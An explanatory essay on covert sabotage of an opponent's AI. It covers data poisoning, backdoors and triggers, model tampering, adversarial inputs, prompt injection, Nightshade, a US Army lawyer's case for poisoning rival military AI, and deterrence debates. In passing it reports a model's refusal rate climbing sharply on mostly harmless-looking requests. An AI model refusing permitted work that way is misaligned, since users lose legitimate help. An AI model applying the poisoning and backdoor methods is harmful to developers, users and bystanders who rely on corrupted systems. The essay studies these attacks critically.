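# Sabotaging an Opponent's AI and the Unpredictable Harm It Can Cause

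## How AI models are trained and where an opponent can interfere

Sabotage of artificial intelligence is the deliberate and secret corruption of an AI system that someone else trains or uses. The saboteur may be a state, a company or a smaller group. The system's owner keeps using it, unaware that anything is wrong. The saboteur does not have to destroy any equipment, because developers build AI systems largely from material that outsiders supply: text from the web, labels from paid strangers, and other people's software and models. People disagree about whether a saboteur can confine the damage to the opponent or will also harm people who were not targets. Much of that disagreement depends on how AI systems are made.

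### Weights and training

Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives the standard account of training, in which the network produces an output and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network when the output is wrong. After a great many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. A model is in practice a file of these numbers, often many billions of them, together with a program for running them. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, but this file contains no written rule for what a tank looks like or when to refuse a request.

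A language model learns by predicting text. Developers cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the weights to lower the quantity

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The sum runs over the training text, and a planted page enters it on the same terms as an honest one.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has had little training in how to respond to users. Post-training is shorter and turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the training makes the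 preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can supply the reward. "Fine-tuning" can also mean any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images years after the original developer finished it.

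Some developers keep their weights private and let customers reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Either kind becomes an agent when connected to software that lets it plan, search the web, run programs or make purchases with little human supervision. A corrupted agent is much more dangerous than a corrupted chatbot because it can do damage itself, without a person having to act on the text it produces.

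### One model from collected text to use

The Apertus models are a convenient case to follow because their developers publish the data, code and training recipe along with the weights. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, nearly all of them weights). Apertus is better documented than most models, but its exposure to outsiders is typical.

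Training starts with public web text. The original Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller 1.5 model on roughly 4 trillion more, including images and audio. For most of that second round, 47.5 per cent of the text-only material came from a single collection of educational web pages compiled by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Another 20.1 per cent came from a multilingual web collection. So two groups of outsiders, the people who wrote the pages and the people who selected them, influenced the model before its developers began work. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that anyone can put something online that might end up in a model's training data.

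The Apertus team required each new text source to be publicly available, pass a review of its licence and origin, and improve results in a small trial run. For the multilingual text, an automatic classifier kept only the top-rated tenth of documents in each language. These checks test for rights, provenance and usefulness, so a handful of well-written malicious pages in an otherwise excellent collection could pass all of them. For images and audio, the team mostly relied on whatever content filtering the datasets' publishers had already done.

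Apertus uses only openly available data. Other developers also buy data or pay people to label it, and military developers have particular reason to. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of measures against military AI, Kwik (2024) observes that labelled pictures of dogs are plentiful, but labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are not. Developers short of data take shortcuts, such as using public datasets without checking the source, having non-experts label the data, or hiring a contractor to do the training. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for a drone project. Each worker's labels slightly affect how the finished system identifies objects.

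An opponent can also interfere through models that developers download and build on. The Apertus 1.5 models started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so the team knew what it was building on. Many developers instead start from a stranger's model and inherit whatever that stranger's data put into it. In the reference entry *Data Poisoning*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues think that such developers face a greater risk from the data behind the original model than from a break-in to their own fine-tuning data. One model can also influence another without any copying of weights, because developers now often train one model on the outputs of another. Apertus's preference training, for example, used answers from a pool of models, with a further model as judge.

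Software and staff are harder to study from outside, but two accidents in the Apertus project show what can go wrong. The team's first attempt to train its 8-billion-parameter model left out the English quality-web, mathematics and code portions of the text without any warning, because the data was scattered across personal directories with no single list and the launch scripts found only part of it. The missing data and a badly chosen training setting made the model worse at handling text, and the team started again. Separately, a program that converted the model for testing dropped one of its settings, also without warning, so the converted copies did worse than the originals. If a capable team can overlook missing data at the start of a run, it might more easily overlook a small deliberate addition, which need not make the model worse at anything the team measures. More than a hundred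 people contributed to the project, and many of them must have been in a position to make such a change. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues list the usual protections: secure networks, restricted buildings, controls on individual computers and training for employees. They add that these protections presuppose that the data come from inside the organisation, which is seldom true of training data.

The developers of Apertus tried to shape the model's character in post-training. They published a charter of principles and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to follow it in a final stage, after worked examples, reinforcement learning and preference training. On the project's own test of agreement with the charter, the model's score rose from 33.4 after the worked examples to 66.7 at the end. Over the same stages, its refusal rate on a set of requests that mostly look worse than they are rose from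 3.6 to 81.5 per cent, with nearly all of the increase during preference training. The upward trend is clear, though the rate itself means little because some of those requests deserve a refusal.

An AI model is aligned, in the sense that matters for sabotage, when it behaves as its owner intends and as its developer has publicly said it will, including in situations neither of them tested. The Apertus charter is one statement of such intentions. Calling a model aligned does not imply moral approval. A targeting system that correctly identifies tanks for an unjust army is aligned in this sense, and a saboteur who makes it miss them has corrupted it.

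Anyone who accepts the terms of use can download the finished Apertus models from Hugging Face, alter them and pass on the result. The Apertus team removed the tendency to refuse from some copies to check what the models could do without it. A saboteur with access to a copy that the owner is about to use could also change its weights or code directly. This method, called model tampering, does not involve the training data.

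### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The crudest version floods the data with errors until the model is useless, which its owner will probably notice. A subtler version leaves the model nearly intact but adds a single hidden flaw.

Kwik explains the refined version with a story about a squad of soldiers ordered to seize an insurgent leader inside a building. The soldiers break into a foyer with a red carpet, fail to look around, and march straight in. Bodyguards standing in plain sight against the walls shoot them. The insurgents had secretly added a rule to the squad's training programme that soldiers should always rush to the centre of a room with a red carpet. The commander could not have discovered the fault, because the squad had never encountered a red carpet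 on an earlier mission.

The added lesson corresponds to data poisoning. The habit it produced corresponds to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The carpet is the trigger in the story, but for a real model it may be a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance. Kwik says the comparison fails in one respect, because real soldiers would have asked their instructors about such an odd rule, while a model simply learns it. Kwik does not dwell on the fact that red carpets are also found in places unconnected to the insurgents, such as hotel lobbies and embassies, and the squad would rush into those just as blindly.

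Some poisoning attacks need no trigger. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues describe attacks that make a model give the wrong output for one particular item, with nothing added to that item at the time of use. A backdoor, by contrast, needs a trigger in the input, whether the saboteur puts it there or it appears by chance.

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = (triggered trials in which the model did what the saboteur wanted) ÷ (all triggered trials)

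If a model shows the planted behaviour in 90 out of 100 trials with the trigger, the attack's success rate is 90 per cent. This figure does not show what happened in the other ten trials or how the model behaves without the trigger. A model that misbehaved on every input would score 100 per cent, although its "backdoor" would be neither hidden nor aimed, so researchers also need the rate of the same behaviour without the trigger. A share of trials is not always the natural measure. Anthropic, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, an attack that took only a few hundred planted documents. The researchers measured how improbable the output text became with the trigger and without it.

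### Four notions from the law of armed conflict

When the opponent is an enemy in war, international humanitarian law limits what a saboteur may do. Other law applies in peacetime or between rival companies. The central humanitarian rules on fighting appear in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) edition of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026) explains that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law. They therefore bind every party to a conflict, whether or not it has signed the treaty. The principles bind human beings, so a commander may use an AI system to estimate civilian losses but may not leave the legal judgement to it.

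An *attack* is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, and the strictest duties apply only to attacks. On the prevailing view, poisoning a dataset can count as an attack if its consequences are violent, even though the act itself is not violent in any ordinary sense. According to the CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, it is widely accepted that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage objects. States disagree about operations that merely stop something from working. Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and several others do not. If a saboteur only wants the enemy's model to fail, whether the strictest duties apply may therefore depend on which of these views is right.

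*Distinction* requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military targets. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Under the Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a method that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. An attacker can therefore break the rule without intending to harm civilians, by using a method that cannot be aimed.

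*Proportionality* applies even when the target is legitimate. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares expected harm with expected military advantage, and actual outcomes do not directly count. Expected harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect harm; the ICRC's example is damage to an electricity supply that water and hospitals depend on. The rule is therefore difficult to apply to a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot estimate.

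*Precautions* are the practical steps that go with the other rules. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Parties must also protect civilians under their own control, so the owner of a military system has duties too. A bomber crew can turn back, but a saboteur whose backdoor is already in the weights of a model on the enemy's computers may be unable to remove it and may never learn where the enemy has used the model.

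## What counts as corrupting an opponent's AI

Corrupting an opponent's AI means deliberately making a hidden change to what the system has learned. A backdoor is one such change, and it stays in the model's weights after the saboteur has gone, whereas most other ways of interfering with an AI system stop working when the interference stops.

"Hidden" means that the owner does not know about the change, even if the material that causes it is on a public website. "What the system has learned" covers both the weights and the code that turns them into outputs, since a saboteur can alter that code to make sound weights produce bad outputs. "Opposed" means opposed over the matter in question, so a saboteur may otherwise be the owner's ally or business partner. Researchers who plant a backdoor in their own model to study it are not saboteurs, and neither is someone who downloads an open-weight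 model and removes its refusals for their own use.

Some specialists use a broader definition. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also counts tampering with the sources a system looks up while it answers. But a model that reads a falsified document can give a false answer without having learned anything, and it will answer correctly again once someone restores the document. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards agency, is closer to the definition above. It separates attacks during training, when an opponent may control data, labels, parameters or code, from attacks on a model already in use.

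The difference is easy to write down. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for an input x, and let a prime mark whatever the opponent has changed:

deceptive input: f(x′; θ)

corruption: f(x; θ′)

backdoor with its trigger present: f(x′; θ′)

When the trigger is absent, a model with a well-made backdoor produces outputs f(x; θ′) close to the original outputs f(x; θ), so the owner's ordinary tests look normal. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the research literature that requires control of both the training data and the input at the time of use.

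### The turtle, and other things that are not corruption

The best-known deceptive input is a toy turtle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used a standard image classifier that others had trained, and did not alter it. They used their full access to its workings to compute a surface pattern that would make the label "rifle" likely on average across many simulated angles, distances, lighting conditions and printing errors. Then they 3D-printed a turtle with that pattern and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed turtle without the pattern correctly every time. The team had picked "rifle" at random, and a baseball made by the same method was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

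None of this changed the classifier. Removing the turtle would have ended the problem, whereas a classifier with corrupted weights might keep misreading ordinary turtles. But a deceptive input can do just as much harm. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post on Articles of War, a law-of-war forum hosted at West Point, describes an imaginary occupied town where a market vendor hands out such turtles. The occupier's automatic sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers on their way home. The occupier's enemy had planned this without anyone altering the guns' software.

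Deception can also work through signals that no human would notice. In a scenario from Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an unmanned convoy broadcasts the codes of a medical transport. The enemy's AI, working as its developers trained it to, classifies the convoy as medical and withholds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones.

Prompt injection means giving a model malicious instructions during use, and it is mainly a problem for language models. NIST explains that these models receive instructions and working material through the same channel, so an opponent can put a command in a web page or document and the model may carry it out. An agent could do serious damage this way. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, however, and the next task is unaffected if the planted text is gone. Systems that keep learning from their input are an exception,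 because that input is also training data and deceiving the system therefore corrupts it. Kwik gives the example of spam filters, which senders can gradually teach to let spam through.

Jamming blocks the radio signals that a drone depends on, and a hijacker breaks into its controls and steers it in the owner's place. Both differ from corruption because neither has to alter what the drone's model has learned. A hijacker also decides where the drone goes next, whereas a saboteur only influences how it behaves, and the owner still chooses when and where to send it. A break-in can be a means of corruption if the intruder uses it to change the model's weights and then leaves.

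Theft leaves the victim's model unchanged. An opponent sends the model many queries to work out its design and weights, which NIST calls model extraction. This often prepares for a worse attack, because an opponent who knows the weights can build much better deceptions, such as the turtle, which required that kind of knowledge.

Honest error is the hardest of these to tell from sabotage. The Apertus launch scripts accidentally left out a large part of the training text. If an opponent had edited the scripts to do the same thing, that would have been corruption, even though the resulting weights could have been identical. An investigator could not tell which had happened from the model alone, and would need evidence of intent from access logs, messages or the people involved.

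### Data poisoning, logic attacks and camouflage

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White sorts the ways of countering AI into data poisoning, logic attacks (which change the algorithm itself) and deceptive inputs, which he considers simply camouflage. By the definition above, only the first two count as corruption. Model tampering belongs with logic attacks, although White's short description does not mention weights. Jamming and hijacking have no obvious place in the scheme, presumably because they work equally well against a drone without AI.

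White's division also reflects when the methods are used. All of them can be used in war, but data poisoning and logic attacks happen mainly in peacetime. White compares poisoned data with poisoned petrol for an armoured vehicle. The petrol damages a recognisable target soon after the sabotage, while poisoned data may do nothing until long afterwards.

Kwik treats a backdoor as a combination of poisoning and deceptive input. The saboteur can do the poisoning years before a war and show the trigger on the battlefield. A saboteur who controls the trigger can then choose when to use it and against what, which someone who has only poisoned a dataset cannot do.

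### Five aims, and how much each depends on prediction

Kwik identifies five military aims an adversary could have in interfering with an AI weapon. These aims apply to deceptive inputs as well as to corruption. The turret in the table is an example of deception.

| What the saboteur wants the system to do | Example | What the saboteur must be able to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Strike its owner's forces | A poisoned weapon identifies its owner's tanks as enemy tanks | A specific error: the owner's forces must register as targets |
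| Strike civilians | A guard turret shoots villagers who carry specially patterned bags from the market, and the public turns against the owner | A specific error: civilians must register as targets |
| Waste fire on anything at all | A drone swarm shoots at trees, barrels or buses while the saboteur's column advances | Only that the fire goes elsewhere |
| Overlook the saboteur's forces | A poisoned weapon classes everyone in sunglasses as a civilian, and the saboteur's soldiers all wear them | That the soldiers go unrecognised; usually not which label they get |
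| Perform worse | A weapon fires into a field or the sky, or not at all, until its owner loses faith in it | Nothing, beyond more errors |

The more specific the error, the harder it is to produce and the less the saboteur can rely on it. Kwik suspects that a saboteur would need some trigger to turn a weapon on its owner, because the owner would soon notice if its systems tended to blow each other up. Getting a weapon to overlook the saboteur's own soldiers is easier. Any label except "soldier" will do, though the saboteur generally cannot see which label the system chose. One version of this aim does need a particular label. If a weapon calls off its attack when too many civilians are near the target, a saboteur who wants to exploit this must make it register civilians who are not there.

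A saboteur who wants an opponent to waste its fire does not care where that fire lands, but it may hit people. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets and did not want English homes destroyed.

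Making a system perform worse is the easiest of the five aims and leaves the most to chance. Smoke that blinds a guided bomb has the same aim, and the bomb may still hit its target, or it may land in a field or a populated area. Kwik's Articles of War post describes a more extreme case, in which intruder drones send false messages to the others in a swarm. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many interactions between its members, so perhaps neither the owner nor the intruder could predict the outcome.

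A saboteur with little access or skill will therefore find it easiest to pursue the aims that leave who gets hurt to chance. Even a predictable error doesn't determine who the victims are. A saboteur may reliably make the AI classify its owner's tanks as hostile but be unable to control whether those tanks are in a desert or next to a hospital. According to Kwik, whether the law treats the saboteur as an attacker depends largely on what harm they intended or could foresee.

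The terms are simpler outside war. Hershkovitz calls poisoning untargeted if the attacker will accept any loss of reliability, and targeted if the attacker needs to change particular outputs. A company could damage the reputation of a rival's product with untargeted poisoning, but it would need a targeted attack to make the rival's fraud detector pass one particular account.

### Four hard cases

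Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer who has permission to change the training data and weights of the owner's model. If the engineer secretly uses that permission to serve someone else's purposes, this is corruption, because the owner gave it for the owner's own purposes. Hershkovitz lists insiders among the possible poisoners, along with states, criminals and corporate competitors. An engineer whom nobody recruited also corrupts the model if they secretly spoil its targeting because they think the owner's war is unjust. This is sabotage even if one admires the engineer, whereas openly refusing to do the work is not.

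A supplier can sabotage its own product, although it seems odd to say so when the supplier made the product and may legally own it. NIST includes suppliers who add malicious code to a model, and notes that handing training over to a more powerful outside party creates an opening for backdoors. The relevant owner here is the customer, who runs the system without knowing what is in it. Most such cases depend on whether the supplier discloses what it has done. If a supplier announces that its model will not help to design weapons, a customer whose request is refused has no grounds to complain of sabotage. But if the supplier secretly trains the model to give one government's agencies worse answers, it has corrupted their AI. Secretly training a model to recommend the supplier's other products also meets the definition, even if "opponent" is a strong word for a company seeking more sales. Secretly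 cutting costs in a way that makes the model slightly worse for everyone does not, because the supplier gains from the savings and has no interest in the customer's failure.

Models also absorb propaganda written for people, because developers collect it with the rest of the web. Hershkovitz distinguishes influence operations, which usually need people to see the content, from poisoning, which can affect users who never see it. The same article can do both. If its author gave no thought to AI, the model has learned something false, but nobody has sabotaged it, because the change to the model was not deliberate. It becomes corruption when the author chooses the wording, quantity or place of publication to influence what models learn. Knowing that models might be trained on it is not enough, since most people who write online now know that. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply,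 because outsiders can see the articles but seldom the plan behind them. The same difficulty affects real campaigns to poison public data.

The artist who poisons images to protect them is the most sympathetic of the four. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that alters pictures in ways people don't notice but that mislead an image generator trained on them. After training on enough doctored pictures of cars, the generator draws a cow when someone asks for a car. Fewer than 100 doctored images could corrupt a single concept in a leading model of the time, because even a common concept like "dog" appears in only about 0.1 per cent of the training data. The damage spread to related ideas, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected pictures of dragons. After attacks on 250 separate concepts, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

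The Nightshade team proposed the tool as a deterrent against companies that ignore artists' requests to leave their work alone. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes a statement in which the team says it wants to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use, so that paying artists becomes the better option, and denies that it set out to break models. One of Nightshade's creators said in Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people have downloaded it.

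Even so, the act fits the definition. The change is deliberate, and the artist and the developer are opposed over the use of the pictures. Developers know that poisoned images exist, because a deterrent has to be public to work, but they do not know which images are poisoned. An artist who clearly labels each treated picture is in a different position, since a developer who takes it anyway has been warned. The protective motive matters a great deal to whether the artist deserves blame, and the developer could have avoided the harm by asking permission, but the people who use the finished model had no way to avoid it. Nightshade differs in its effect on these users from Glaze, an earlier tool from the same university. Glaze interferes with people who train their own copies of a model to imitate one artist, while Shan and colleagues say plainly that Nightshade is meant to alter the base model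 for all its users. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* describes Glaze as the "defensive" tool and Nightshade as the offensive one.

*LightShed* has since presented a method that identified 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and that can also remove the alterations. A company determined to use the images can probably do so after cleaning them. The cleaning is extra work, though surely less than the Nightshade team intended.

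## The case for sabotage and the argument that it cannot be aimed

Some people want their government to corrupt its opponents' AI and think it can do so responsibly. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes a detailed case for this in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025). Conti wants the United States to secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before any war begins, so that the systems work badly when American forces face them.

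### Poisoning as a covert weapon

Conti argues for sabotage partly because poisoning is fairly cheap, while an opponent who suspects it has to spend heavily to find and repair the damage. The rewards could also be large. Enemy drones might fail to recognise American vehicles, or reconnaissance software might misread the terrain. Even suspicion would help, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human judgement.

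The other attraction is secrecy. Under Title 50, the part of American law that governs covert action, the president must formally approve an operation and notify Congress, but the government does not have to admit to it publicly. Conti cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for intelligence agencies and the military working together under this law. Poisoning could take place in peacetime, as part of the secret preparation that militaries and intelligence agencies already do.

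Conti responds to the worry about civilians by proposing that attackers follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even where they are not legally binding. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker would poison a model that identifies military vehicles but not any system that supports civilian infrastructure. Under proportionality, the attacker would build triggers that work only in "clearly defined military scenarios". The goal is "controlled degradation" of the enemy's decisions.

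Conti is more careful than many who write about secret weapons, and warns against promising that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", preferring to say that it may make misidentification more likely. But a planner who can promise only more errors cannot say which errors will occur. Conti also defines data poisoning as causing models "to operate unpredictably", which is hard to reconcile with controlled degradation. Most of the control has to come from the trigger, and Conti gives no evidence that a saboteur can make one narrow enough in a model someone else trains.

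Conti also concedes that opponents may go on using corrupted systems, "especially if they still yield destructive results". In that case the United States would benefit from delays, misfires and overcorrections, but Conti does not say where the misfires would land. If the sabotage led to civilian deaths, the United States would be at least partly responsible. Conti expects the opponent to try to shift the blame to the United States, and recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and a prepared information campaign.

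Conti acknowledges that the United States is exposed to retaliation because its military and defence contractors rely on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. Another danger is that American developers could train on public data that their own government had poisoned.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper that describes a different use for sabotage, as a deterrent. They predict that no great power would do nothing while a rival became the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Each state would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and the threat could hold both back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to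 strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning and answer critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, and no rival could rely on its promise not to. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. Sabotage is feasible at present because data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. The threatened measures range from covert interference with training to physical destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists similar measures in order of escalation, with model poisoning between cyberattacks and the destruction of data centres.

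Critics doubt that anyone would believe the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats an objection he had made with two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, although clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself might change that. Two of them had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become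 dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that securing a project against sabotage takes time and effort that a state in a race can hardly spare. That is a fair answer for the next few years, but it no longer applies once a state has secured its project.

Timing is a harder problem. Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that progress is harder to see from outside than the paper acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one threshold, when a large fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of superintelligence, objects that this process might take only days or weeks,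 leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect it to take months or years.

They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a rival would have to learn about an AI breakthrough from spies.

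The RAND critics also ask why a state would give in to the threat, since it loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or its rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must spend money on protection and has a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

Much of the argument turns on how far the nuclear comparison holds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) writes the nuclear case as a formula for V*, the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

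V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is the cost of acting. If I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth 102 when the chance of success is even, and 1,920 when it is one in twenty. Weapons that can survive a first strike lower π, which makes waiting the sensible choice. The formula does not apply to a race for superintelligence if the winner can dominate everyone else, because the loser has nothing left to retaliate with.

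Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, treat such differences from nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but argue that their scheme doesn't need retaliation, because it works by stopping a project early, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. This reply is coherent, but it gives up the threat of retaliation that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems better able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also stresses resilience.

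Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the dispute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay the project by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

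0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how the idea can be plausible at every step and still probably fail.

The debate is mostly about whether sabotage would stop a project, with little discussion of what a corrupted model would do if the project went ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors do consider bystanders when they discuss physical attacks, and want data centres to be far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Distance would not contain a poisoned model, because its owner can copy it to any city.

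Deterrence also requires the opponent to know about the threat, while Conti's planted flaws work best if the opponent never learns of them. Delaney points out that China might put a backdoor in an American model or merely claim that it had, and that either could stop the United States from trusting the model with sensitive work. A false claim may be the least dangerous form of sabotage, since it leaves nothing in the model to misfire.

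### Four premises

The argument against aiming does not depend on superintelligence. It applies to any AI system with enough influence over people's lives:

1. Opponents can reach the system's training.
2. They cannot confine the effect to the target they have in mind.
3. The owner does not notice and keeps using the system.
4. The system can do grave harm.

Sabotage therefore harms people whom nobody chose as targets. The saboteur could not foresee who they would be, and neither could the owner, who did not know that anything was wrong with the AI.

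The premises establish only that sabotage can cause such harm, and how often it does so matters a great deal. If each premise held in half of the cases where the earlier ones held, one operation in sixteen would end in such harm. That would be a serious risk for a weapon that states might use many times, but the harm would be far from certain in any one operation.

Hershkovitz thinks that tampering with an AI's training is often easier than ordinary hacking, because a saboteur may be able to use public sources instead of breaking into a classified system. One objection is that armies do not train missile seekers on public web pages. Conti, who wants such operations to succeed, admits that China and Russia are developing ways to verify their data and watch their models for odd behaviour, and that the surest method, using a compromised engineer, is also the hardest and riskiest.

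The objection is strong for a weapon that an army trains entirely on its own guarded data, but weaker when the army adapts a general-purpose model, because that model has already been trained on other data. Settling the question would require knowing how little data can change a large model, which researchers have begun to measure, and where military systems get their data, which governments seldom disclose.

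White, the legal scholar who compared poisoned data with poisoned petrol, argues that a saboteur cannot confine the effects of poisoned data. Civilian and military developers mix, share and reuse datasets, so interference meant for one military system can spread to civilian infrastructure or humanitarian work. Once a model has learned from poisoned data, the effect may be extremely difficult or impossible to remove. Automated decisions may then pass the harm on without anyone reviewing them.

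For these reasons, the poisoned material will probably spread, but it won't necessarily cause harm wherever it ends up. A backdoor that reaches a hospital's model does nothing there if its trigger never appears, which is why Conti's proposal for narrow triggers is the best objection to the second premise. A careful saboteur could also choose data with few civilian uses, such as pictures of one army's vehicles.

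Even so, the trigger has to stay narrow in a model that the saboteur did not train and may never get to examine. Even a trigger that works exactly as planned can go off when civilians are nearby. Useful evidence would come from experiments that count how often a planted behaviour appears without its trigger, in response to inputs that resemble the trigger, and after someone has retrained the model for another purpose.

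**Continued use.** Hershkovitz thinks sabotage is hard to detect. Poisoned data that look valid are hard to screen out, audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions, and some corruption stays dormant until a crisis. But an army that sees its drones behaving strangely will probably investigate. Conti hopes the army will stop trusting them, and if it stops using them, the sabotage may even protect bystanders.

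Conti's concession exposes a problem with the third premise. If an owner notices that a weapon is unreliable and fires it anyway, the premise is false as worded, yet people still get hurt. The argument would be stronger if the premise said only that the owner keeps using the system, whether or not they notice the fault. An owner who had noticed would be less surprised by the harm and would deserve more of the blame. Blind trials could test the original wording. One team would corrupt some models and leave others alone, and a second team would try to tell them apart using the checks that owners normally run. Testing the revised wording would require evidence about what armies do with weapons they have come to distrust.

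The second and third premises are also in tension. The more often an effect shows up, the more people it hurts, but the more likely the owner is to find it. The argument is most persuasive for corruption that is rare in testing but common in use, for instance because war exposes the system to conditions its testers never tried.

**Grave harm**

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the warning was false. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and the military then prepared to intercept the ship by force.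 The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources. No saboteur was involved, but a saboteur could want to cause exactly this kind of mistake.

The same incident provides the best objection to the fourth premise, because people stopped the operation. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that officials found the error only shortly before the planned start. A system that only advises can do little damage if somebody checks its advice against independent evidence. These checks help less when the system acts by itself or when decisions must be quick.

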